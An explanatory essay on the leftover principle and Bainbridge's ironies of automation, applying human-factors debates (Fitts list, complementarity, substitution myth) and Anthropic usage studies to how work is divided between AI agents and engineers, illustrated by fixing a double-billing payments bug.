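# The leftover principle and the ironies of automation when AI agents take the easy steps

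## What is the leftover principle, and what are the ironies of automation?

Under the leftover principle, designers automate every step that technology permits and leave the rest to people. Few designers would state this as their policy, but they arrive at it by asking what the machine can do without asking what sort of job remains. An irony of automation is a case in which automating work produces the opposite of what people expected, such as a plant that depends more on its operators' skill after automation than before. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named these cases in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

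Both ideas belong to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them. Its classic cases are cockpits, air traffic control centres and the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. AI agents have brought the same design problem to software and office work.

### Steps, agents and a faulty payment

A step is one part of a task that a designer can give to a person or a machine. Human-factors authors also call it a "function", "subfunction" or "subtask". Function allocation is the design decision about which steps go to people and which to machines. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report for NASA on cockpit automation, Johnson treats people and automation as one team and function allocation as dividing work among its members. The decision comes early because procedures,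 screens and training all depend on it. If a project team never discusses function allocation, it still makes the decision by default.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between them. A chat assistant, by contrast, waits for a new question after each answer. In *Ironies of Agentic AI*, Reinbold (2025) relays Michael Coté and Camille Crowell-Lee's description of how an agent works. The agent breaks a request into a plan, carries out each part by calling other software or running code, then checks the results and adjusts. In their example, an agent booking a restaurant looks up the customer's past reservations and reviews, checks the weather in case the customer likes to sit outside, searches for free tables and books one. In theory, the customer can step in at any point.

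Fixing faulty software is a longer job. Suppose a shop complains that a payments service, the software that charges its customers' cards, has billed some of them twice. To understand the fault, someone has to ask the shop what should have happened (the second charge might be for a genuine second order), reproduce the fault on a test copy of the system, and find its cause. Deciding what to do means comparing the possible fixes and accepting the risk of the chosen one. Changing the software means writing the fix, writing tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended), and running them. Releasing it means approving the new version for live use, watching it once it handles real payments, and recovering if it fails. These eleven steps fall into four groups. The right-hand column shows who does each step if the company follows the leftover principle.

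| Group | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Ask the reporter what should happen | Person |
| Understand | Reproduce the fault | Agent |
| Understand | Find the cause | Agent |
| Decide | Compare possible fixes | Agent |
| Decide | Accept the risk | Person |
| Change | Write the fix | Agent |
| Change | Write tests | Agent |
| Change | Run tests | Agent |
| Release | Approve | Person |
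| Release | Watch | Agent |
| Release | Recover if it fails | Person |

The agent does seven steps and the person does the four left over. The agent's steps separate most of those four from one another.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the Kyoto University doctoral thesis *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hirose (2020) compares the leftover principle with two alternatives and credits the three-principle scheme to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and colleagues.

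The attraction of the leftover principle is efficiency. Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors, thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized", according to Kitchen Soap (2013), a blog on running large websites. R. W. Bailey named the practice "leftover allocation" in the 1982 handbook *Human Performance Engineering*.

In a passage that appears on Kitchen Soap, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel divide the work left to humans into two sets. The first is work that is too infrequent or too expensive to automate. Much of it is trivial, such as loading a conveyor belt, sweeping the floor or assembling products in small batches. The second is work that is too complex, too rare or too irregular to automate, and it may include tasks that the designers could not analyse or did not even imagine.

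Hirose gives an example of the difficult kind from Japanese steelmaking. Staff adjust how much material goes straight to the next process and how much goes into storage. An engineer at a steel company says that good adjustments improve the flow of material through production, but nobody can explain systematically why they work. Experienced workers have this knowledge, and many are now retiring.

In the payments example, recovering from a failed release is plainly difficult work. Accepting the risk and approving the release fit neither set well. An agent could record an approval in a second, but the company keeps these steps with a person because it wants someone to answer for them. Bainbridge had already noticed that people remain in automated systems for reasons other than efficiency, such as the public's unwillingness to accept high-risk systems with no human component. So "whatever the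 machine cannot do" is a slightly loose description of the leftovers, because they include steps that an organisation will not let the machine do.

The comparison principle gives each step to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Hollnagel calls it the compensatory principle because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Unlike the leftover principle, it at least requires the designer to think about what people are good at. It also sets a higher standard for automation, since the machine must do a step better than a person rather than just be able to do it.

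Under the complementarity principle, the designer considers the whole task and divides the work so that person and machine support each other and the person can still control the whole. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, describe a growing body of researchers who favour this view and write of partnership, teamwork or even symbiosis between human and machine. They grant that such theories give a broad view of what a designer should consider, but object that the theories do not specify whether to automate a given function. This objection is fair if the principle is meant to tell designers how to divide the work, but it has less force if designers use the principle to check whether a proposed division would leave the person able to control the result.

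The principles give different answers about who should find the cause of the double billing. Under the leftover principle, the agent should, because it can. Under the comparison principle, whoever is better at it should, and that might vary with the fault. An engineer who built the billing code could be better than the agent at finding only some bugs. A designer who follows the complementarity principle would also consider what happens after the release. If the fix fails at night, an engineer will have to recover the service, and one who helped find the cause will know where to look. The designer might therefore have the engineer and the agent work on it together, even if the agent would be quicker alone.

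### The Fitts list and its forgotten warnings

The founding document of the comparison principle is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). In it, ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University reported to the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of American air traffic control. The planners could aim for a fully automatic system in which a human served chiefly as a monitor, or they could leave primary responsibility with human controllers and give them better data and displays. To help with that choice, the report gave some general answers about what humans and machines each did better.

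The result was a list of eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list. In six of them, people seemed better than machines at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgment. In the other five, machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

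The psychologists limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and, in a passage de Winter and Dodou quote, admitted that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build later. In 1951 no one had built a machine that reasoned inductively. Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou could point to machine learning, and to computers that matched or beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. Any division of tasks based on comparing people with machines can therefore become outdated as machines improve.

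The list has also persisted despite many critics, who object to much more than its age. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found practitioners still used the list, or a variant of it, more than any other technique for allocating functions. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory on nuclear plant control, presents the first findings of a systematic literature review that covers the list.

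In practice, the comparison principle and the leftover principle often divide work in much the same way. De Winter and Dodou observe that machines usually get the routine, repetitive work while people get diagnosis, planning and decisions, as the list would predict. As machines improve, there is less difference between asking whether a machine can do a step and asking whether it does the step better than a person. A designer who compares people and machines fairly, one step at a time, can still leave people with a set of leftover steps.

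Fitts and his colleagues anticipated some of the trouble. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead, and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute the claim that people are extremely poor monitors, and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it.

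The chapter that contains the list includes two more warnings, both quoted by de Winter and Dodou. The first is that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without an adequate understanding of the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. Researchers now call this situation awareness, meaning a person's current grasp of what is happening in the work and what is likely to happen next. The second is about skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand. For such reasons, the psychologists wanted people to have active roles.

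De Winter and Dodou conclude that much of the later discussion of the ironies of automation is itself ironic, because the Fitts report had raised the same issues decades earlier. They are right that the report came first, but its 1951 warnings were brief and rested more on specialists' considered judgment than on experiments with automated systems, few of which existed then. Bainbridge collected such problems and traced them to a common source in how designers think about operators.

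### Bainbridge's ironies

The timing of Bainbridge's paper was partly due to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor suffered a partial meltdown. Investigators counted operator errors among the causes. Strauch's 2017 tribute of the same title, *Ironies of Automation*, recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge was among the researchers who explained why this would only make things worse. Her "brief paper" takes up five pages of the journal *Automatica*, including references. By November 2016, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that cited it.

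Bainbridge wrote mainly about process control, in which operators and instruments keep a plant's physical process on course, though she took some examples from aircraft cockpits. Such plants were seldom fully automated or fully manual. Normal running and shutdown might be automatic, for example, while people handled start-up and anything abnormal. She was mainly concerned with what she called the "classic" approach, in which the automatic system controls the process and a human operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

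She defined irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and distinguished it from paradox, a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. Her broadest irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

Two of the ironies are about designers. A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and conclude that the system would be better without one. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge had no figures on this. She explained that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because the numbers were hard to interpret. Operators may report some types of error more readily than others, and experts may disagree about where an error began.

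Bainbridge's other irony about designers is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator may then face "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in doing them. Bainbridge was describing the leftover principle, though she did not call it that, and she held it responsible for the problems she went on to discuss.

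She sorted the operator's remaining work into monitoring and taking over. Monitoring means checking that the automatic system is working correctly and, if it isn't, calling a more experienced operator or stepping in. Taking over means doing one of the machine's steps by hand, usually at short notice. In a process plant, this requires the manual skill to steady the process and the ability to diagnose the fault before shutting down or recovering.

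Partly automated driving leaves the driver with the same two duties. While the car steers and keeps its speed, the driver has to watch the road and take control, perhaps within seconds, if the car meets something it cannot handle.

How hard it is to take over depends partly on whether the operator can simply stop the process. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge's answer was to do it automatically. The hard cases are processes that someone has to stabilise while they continue, such as her example of an aircraft in flight. A payments service falls somewhere between. If a new version is faulty, an engineer can often restore the old one in minutes, but that does not return money the service wrongly took, and shops will keep sending payments while the engineer works out which customers to refund.

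In the payments example, recovering the service is what Bainbridge calls taking over. Monitoring is split between the agent, which watches the live service, and the person, who checks the agent's work only when approving the release. An operator in Bainbridge's control rooms was at least sitting in front of the instruments before the alarm went off, but the engineer called to recover the payments service may not have seen it since approving the release.

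In 2024, Simkute and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to generative AI in *Ironies of Generative AI*. Since 2025, practitioners such as Reinbold and Friedrichsen (*AI and the ironies of automation*) have applied it to AI agents. Both argue mainly by analogy with industrial plants and cockpits. Friedrichsen says the analogy holds only if the automation is incomplete, so that a person still has to check the results and step in when they are wrong.

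## Why do critics reject giving people whatever machines cannot do?

Many people expect the leftover steps to be the best part of a job. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments in debates about AI, found 17 speakers who reasoned that AI frees people for creative work and judgment by taking over routine work. In the payments example, the engineer would stop writing tests and spend more time on risks and customers.

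The economist David Autor's findings partly support this hope. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports his finding that jobs tended to lose routine tasks and gain abstract ones between 1977 and 2018. But he adds that much depends on what automation removes. If it removes supporting activities, people can specialise in what they do best. If it removes an occupation's main activity, the remaining work is generic and many more people could do it.

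A designer who follows the leftover principle never asks which of these will happen, and the critics start roughly there. Some of their arguments apply only to the leftover principle, while others apply to any method that assigns steps one at a time, including the Fitts list, the 1951 comparison of what people and machines do better.

### Engineering limits decide what is left

The simplest objection is that people are left with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Those tasks depend on what engineers managed to automate by a certain date and within a certain budget, and these limits do not make the remaining steps suitable for a person. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer, had noticed the pattern by 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* he described large information and control systems whose operators were responsible mainly for functions "that it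 proved infeasible to automate". He called these systems "semi-automatic" because they were meant to be fully automatic but had fallen short.

Designers may leave a task to people because automating it would cost too much, even if a machine could do it. In *Three laws good* (2018), Cook, Simpson and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems describe steering software for a craft with several control surfaces. The software may assume that all the surfaces work. Engineers can also design and test it for the loss of one surface, but each further surface that might fail multiplies the combinations to test, and the cost of showing that the software works grows exponentially. The easiest way to save money is to leave those cases to the human operator, often on the grounds that operators used to control the vehicle without trouble. Cook and colleagues call this "residualization". They point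 out that the older systems probably had more operators, who also steered regularly.

However, a division of work can be good even if its origin is arbitrary. Asking the shop what should have happened to its customers' cards is a good step for an engineer, whatever the reason the agent doesn't do it. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review of research on joint work, reports earlier studies suggesting that collaboration works best when the AI delegates tasks to people, rather than the reverse. A machine that keeps what it can handle and passes on the rest may therefore perform well.

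The objection does show that a good result under the leftover principle is luck. The payments company would have to check each of the engineer's four steps separately, and recovering the service at night would look much worse than talking to the shop. It would also have to repeat the check whenever a better agent comes out, because the limit of what agents can do would have moved.

### Complementary or comparable?

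In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all, although according to de Winter and Dodou he accepted that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe both in the same engineering terms, which suit machines. Once a designer has described a human function that way, engineers can generally build a machine that performs it more efficiently. Jordan concluded that "to the extent that man becomes comparable to a machine", nobody needs the person any more.

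Jordan preferred to treat people and machines as complementary. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility, so a system needs both. In the double billing case, the engineer and the agent would look for the cause together, instead of the job going to whichever is better at finding causes. The agent might search the logs while the engineer, who remembers that the shop changed its checkout page last week, suggests where to look.

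Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines is itself a comparison, which is a problem for his position. De Winter and Dodou class it as a reduced form of the Fitts list. The contrast has also aged badly, because an agent that changes its plan after a failed test is fairly flexible and may not produce the same fix twice. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* similarly notes that later researchers used to see people as better suited to creative, intuitive or strategic roles, a division that generative AI blurs. Jordan's claim that the performance of the pair matters more than which of them does better at each step has held up better.

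Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) renewed this criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that engineers have always compared people with machines on technological premises, and that people rarely compare well. As a result, the field of human factors has treated variability in how people work as a defect to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation. Hollnagel and Dekker consider this variability indispensable, because the work that designers imagine always differs from the work that people actually do, and people make up the difference by adapting.

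The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly it. But the aircraft had software the pilots didn't know about that could push the nose down, and it did so in two fatal accidents. The pilots had no chance to learn beforehand what they would have to do.

Hollnagel and Dekker are less convincing about the history. As evidence of Fitts's outlook, they quote a complaint from page iv of the 1951 report that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". But de Winter and Dodou note that the foreword, on page v, quotes a warning that human engineering must avoid "exclusive use of the 'machine' model" of behaviour. Still, the argument about variability does not depend on who said what in 1951. A payments company that accepted it would let the engineer question the agent, run a separate test, or depart from the release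 procedure when something happens that the procedure does not cover, instead of offering only "approve" and "reject" buttons.

### The paradox of the exactly described step

In 1962 Fitts himself argued that if psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. Failure to build one "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. In 1987 James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, turned this into an argument against the list. He reasoned that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and that only the "ill-defined flexibility" of a human being will serve for the rest. People are then left with the steps nobody can specify, which are also the hardest to write procedures or plan training for.

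Bainbridge found a related problem with having people monitor automation. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it more quickly than the operator and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator's judgment over the computer's.

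De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious because the 1951 list explicitly included human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, and so never implied that a machine could replace people entirely. Their reply shows that the list is not contradictory, but it does not answer Reason's complaint, since people are still given exactly the steps that nobody can describe.

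AI agents are a bigger problem for the paradox than this reply is. Engineers no longer have to describe a step exactly before a machine can do it, because a model can learn from examples. Agents find the causes of unfamiliar software faults even though nobody has written down complete rules for doing so. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI lets companies codify tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully explain, and move it from local experts to a central system. If they are right, machines may eventually take over even the steelworkers' unexplained adjustments to the flow of material.

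Part of the paradox remains when the difficulty is in choosing the goal rather than the method. A test can show whether the payments service charges a card once or twice, but not whether the customer meant to place a second order or how much risk of another fault the company should accept. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for software engineering by agents, in which people resolve ambiguities in the requirements, define acceptable consequences, approve releases and judge how they turn out. It gives agents routine triage, log analysis and preliminary review.

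This division is similar to the one in the payments example, but it comes with a reason for giving people their steps. That reason does not remove the danger, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* also warns that people who handle only rare and difficult cases don't get the routine practice they need to handle them well.

### The substitution myth

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that a designer cannot move one step between a person and a machine without changing the others. MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for lists like Fitts's. Sarter and colleagues introduced the term "substitution myth" in 1997 for the mistaken belief that a machine can simply take a person's place in one step.

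Dekker and Woods argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and requires them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker later added that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. A list of fixed strengths is therefore a poor guide to dividing work, because the division changes what people are good at. Dekker and Woods advise developers to stop asking who does what and to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

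Suppose the payments company gives the agent just one step, finding the cause. This also changes some of the other ten. An engineer who traces a fault through the code also learns which other services can trigger a charge, and may notice a second weakness. That knowledge helps later in comparing fixes, accepting the risk and recovering from a failed release. If the agent finds the cause, the engineer begins those steps by reading the agent's explanation and deciding whether to believe it, which is work that the table of steps doesn't include.

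*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which sets out patterns for working with AI, describes the same effect as a trade-off in which handing one part of a job to AI makes that part more efficient but a worse fit with the whole. It proposes that the person review the output against the goal of the whole task and integrate it with its surroundings. This advice is sensible, but it gives the person another new step.

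Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of operating theatres (Cook and Woods, 1996) that shows how much extra work a new machine can create. Anaesthetic teams had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart operations. They had to reconfigure it before every procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Technicians plugged in cables, labelled channels, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although the machine never showed it without this preparation.

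The same paper states that substitution does work when the parts do not interact and there is no appreciable wear. This makes the argument more useful to a designer than a blanket rejection. Running tests comes close to meeting the condition. An engineer who started the tests and waited for the results probably learned little by waiting, so an agent can take over that step with few effects elsewhere. Finding the cause of a failure is much further from meeting it. Dekker and Woods are right that a designer cannot assume the other steps will stay the same, but how much they change depends greatly on which step the agent takes over.

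The assumption is still common. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) cites Bradshaw and colleagues' list of "seven deadly myths" about autonomous systems, which includes the idea that machines are simple substitutes for human capabilities. Something like it also appears in proposals for AI agents, such as *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), in which a "Manager Agent" breaks a project into a graph of tasks and their dependencies, then assigns the tasks to "workers", who may be AI agents or people. Such a graph can easily show that someone must find the cause of a failure before anyone can write the fix, but it won't show that whoever finds the cause will be better prepared to recover the service unless someone adds that information.

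### What the Fitts list still has going for it

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains or predicts how designers divide work, rather than as a method for dividing it. They judge it by six criteria borrowed from cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. Critics complain that the list leaves out job satisfaction, fatigue, learning, organisational context and much else. De Winter and Dodou answer that no theory should include everything, and that the list captures the most important regularity, that people automate a function when a machine does it better.

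The critics also describe researchers' attempt to include more factors, a model that times messages to car drivers by calculating mental workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. It gives precise numbers for one narrow problem, and the critics doubt that the numbers would hold outside the laboratory.

This answers the objection that the list is crude. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that designers should not follow the list, because a theory could correctly predict that companies will leave people with awkward fragments of work without showing that they should. Most of the critics would agree with the prediction. The prediction is also less accurate than it was in 2011. The list assigns inductive reasoning and improvisation to people, but in the payments example the agent finds the cause and compares the fixes. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's shorter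 version, in which people deal with the "big picture" and the computer with the details, fits a little better, although an engineer restoring a failed payments service will also have to deal with many details.

Defenders also point out that the 1951 report foresaw the ironies of automation, but de Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the list itself does not model them. A designer who works only from the eleven statements will miss the report's warnings about lost skills and emergencies. Fitts was harder on the list than his defenders are. In 1962 he said that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

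The defence is strongest on practical matters. Complementarity offers no definite way to decide what to automate, and de Winter and Dodou add that its theories are hard to test because they contain few claims that evidence could contradict. They also cite Gavan Lintern's reply to Dekker and his colleagues, in which he argued that anyone who wants to work with engineers cannot seriously abandon function allocation.

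The payments company shows why, because someone there has to decide before the agent starts which systems it may change and whether it may release a fix without approval. Those permissions are a function allocation, and asking how people and machines can get along together does not settle them. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, likewise calls the allocation of roles critical to system design, but finds little progress on it in more than 60 years. This supports Lintern's view that the allocation question needs an answer, and the critics' view that existing methods have done little to answer it.

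*The generative paradox* (2026) proposes "developmental function allocation," which still divides work between people and machines but counts the human capability that a division produces or preserves as one of its outcomes. The payments company could still let the agent find the cause, but it would have to count the engineer's lost practice against that choice. This answers much of Dekker and Woods's objection, provided the company can measure the loss.

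### Nuclear plants and AI agents

Nuclear regulators need to resolve the dispute because they review how each new plant divides functions between people and machines. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...?*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore reviewed the research since 1983. They screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. Few mentioned the Fitts list by name, but its influence was clear. In nearly all the papers that discussed keeping people in the loop, researchers wanted people to retain authority over decisions while machines did routine work.

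Research on the leftover principle leans clearly towards the critics. Many papers argued against automating every task that can be automated. Most favoured a moderate level of automation, where the machine either waits for a person's approval before acting or acts and then gives the person a limited time to intervene. The papers on keeping people in the loop also preferred dynamic allocation to a fixed division, so that steps move between person and machine as conditions change. At the payments company, the engineer might diagnose some faults during quiet weeks and leave that work to the agent during busy ones.

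This agreement is weaker evidence about AI agents than the number of papers suggests. Much of the research predates them, and the reviewers excluded studies of driving. The reviewers also did not screen results from search terms that returned more than 1,000 hits, though they recovered 44 sources by checking reference lists. A more basic weakness is that Dickerson and colleagues explain the consensus on decisions by saying machines cannot yet exercise judgment and expertise well enough. This reasoning follows the leftover principle, and it stops holding when machines improve. A company has a longer-lasting reason if it keeps decisions with people to maintain their skill or to have someone answer for the result.

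*Function Allocation*, the Idaho National Laboratory paper, also uses leftover reasoning at the start of its method. It begins with two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. Designers need to divide the work only if the answer to either question is no. The second question concerns the machine's limits, and it comes before any question about what job the operator will have.

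Writers on AI agents have taken both sides. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* favours having people set goals and oversee the work as a whole instead of approving most critical decisions, because the Manager Agent would relieve them of coordination. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people find it harder to intervene reliably as an automated system becomes more capable, and that they are least prepared for the rare cases in which oversight matters most.

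Both could be right, since the first is mainly about ordinary days and the second is about days when something goes wrong. A company whose failures are rare and easy to reverse might reasonably accept the first arrangement. The payments company has more reason to worry about failures, because restoring the old software does not refund anyone.

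## Which steps do AI agents take, and which are left to people?

The ironies of automation rest partly on the idea that machines take the easy steps, but whether AI agents do so depends on what "easy" means. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Bainbridge as arguing that automation leaves people with the residual tasks that are hardest. The payments example doesn't quite fit. The agent finds the cause of the double billing, which might take an engineer two days, and the engineer approves the release, which might take a minute.

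### Four meanings of "easy"

An "easy" step may be quick for a person to do, easy to specify (someone can state in advance what a good result would look like), easy to check afterwards, or low in consequence (a mistake would do little harm). Here is a rough judgment on each meaning for six of the eleven steps in the payments example.

| Step | Quick for a person | Easy to specify | Easy to check | Low in consequence | Who does it |
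|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Find the cause | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Compare possible fixes | No | No | No | Yes | Agent |
| Watch the live service | No | Yes | No | No | Agent |
| Approve the release | Yes | No | No | No | Person |
| Recover if it fails | No | No | Yes | No | Person |

No other column matches the last one exactly. Specification and consequence come closest, with one exception each. The agent compares fixes, although nobody can specify exactly what makes one fix better than another, and it watches live payments, where the consequence of missing a fault is lost money. Ease of checking does not match the division between agent and engineer at all. The engineer can see that a recovery has worked because cards are charging correctly again, but may not learn that the agent is missing faults until a customer complains.

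Margondai and colleagues' review of AI performance bears on two of these meanings. It concludes that AI systems have quickly passed human experts on tasks that are "bounded, well-specified, evaluable", such as graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. These tasks are easy to specify and check, but very hard for most people. How quickly a person could do a task also matters less than it did. The review cites a finding by METR, a research nonprofit, that the length of task AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured length by the time a human professional would need.

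### What engineers hand over

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. The engineers and researchers tended to give Claude work that was well defined, easy to check or low-stakes, such as throwaway research code (Anthropic, 2025). One engineer recommended Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

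Engineers often kept quick tasks for themselves, including some of the easiest steps. One would probably not bother using Claude for a task of under ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which explaining the many things Claude didn't know about the team's code took longer than doing the work.

Boredom, which is distinct from the four meanings, also mattered. On average, respondents said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They kept high-level thinking for themselves, as well as design decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation.

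Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. So in most of the work they did with Claude, an engineer was still steering the agent or checking what it did. The division between people and agents is usually less clear than it looks in the payments table, which has one name beside each step.

The transcripts also show that the division of work between Claude and people changed between February and August 2025. The share of Claude Code use that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. The longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The shares cover only work done with Claude, so they do not show how much design work people still did without it. The respondents were also not anonymous,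 and they were answering their employer's questions about its own product.

### Skilled work and unskilled work

Software engineers are an unusual group. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) looked across the economy, using a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from companies that had built Claude into their own software, all from November 2025. They matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves.

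O*NET does not list the schooling that each task requires, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the task's wording. The predictions averaged 13.2 years of schooling for tasks across the economy and 14.4 years for tasks that people brought to Claude. If the tasks brought to Claude disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would require less education on average than before, which is nearly the opposite of the hope that AI will take the drudgery and leave people the demanding work.

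The effect varies by occupation. A travel agent would lose the planning of tour packages (13.5 years of schooling) and keep printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payments (11.5). A property manager would lose routine records and rent comparisons but keep securing loans and negotiating with architects. The differences in schooling are often small, and schooling is a poor measure of expertise. Appel and colleagues note that connecting wires to a circuit breaker counts as a low-education task, though it could rank highly on a measure of expertise.

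Counting tasks can also mislead, because some fill most of the day. Appel and colleagues therefore estimated the share of a worker's time that Claude could successfully cover. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appeared in the conversations, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes the most time. For radiologists, Claude covered tasks such as interpreting images and writing reports, but not hands-on or administrative work. By contrast, Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks but not their laboratory research, which takes the most time.

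The estimate for radiologists most clearly challenges the idea that people are left with the hardest steps, though it concerns what Claude could cover and does not show that hospitals have handed over diagnosis. A conversation about a task may also help a person do it without replacing any of the work, as when a teacher prepares a lecture with Claude but still has to give it.

Difficulty had little effect on success. Claude succeeded in 70% of chat tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% of those at college level. Task length mattered more when nobody was there to correct Claude. In companies' automated use, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. It crossed 50% at 3.5 hours, while in chat the trend would not reach 50% until about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that people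 in a conversation break the work into smaller pieces and correct mistakes as they go. They also warn that people choose which tasks to bring to Claude and may avoid those they expect it to fail.

In the March 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that chat tasks had shifted, on average, toward slightly lower-paid work. This shift is weak evidence that people were using AI less for skilled work, because coding was also moving out of chat and into automated workflows.

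The June edition, also from Anthropic (2026), added a survey because usage records could not show how Claude affected people outside their sessions. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives figures for about 9,700 respondents. About 33% thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought it could handle 60% to 90%, and 4% said it could do their entire job. So about half of respondents put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker result than the headline claims.

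Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found no occupation in O*NET in which Claude handles every task, so people in each one still have some work to do.

### Where the boundary stood in late 2026

Chat records are a limited guide to agents because agents take many actions between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

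This division resembles the one in the payments example, where the engineer accepts the risk and the agent writes the fix. But people's share of planning is probably smaller across all agent work than in this study, because the researchers excluded sessions that ran without a person, which they describe as a substantial part of the total.

Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes releasing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If the payments company followed this pattern, its agents would be moving into the last group of steps, where mistakes reach customers. The drop in fixing could reflect growth in other uses or fewer faults to fix, so it does not mean that people took debugging back.

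The planning that people kept depended on knowing the subject. Sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the model rated the user a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when it rated the user intermediate or better. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded by the same measure 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who has never written Python can still tell an agent which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and notice when its month-end figures are wrong.

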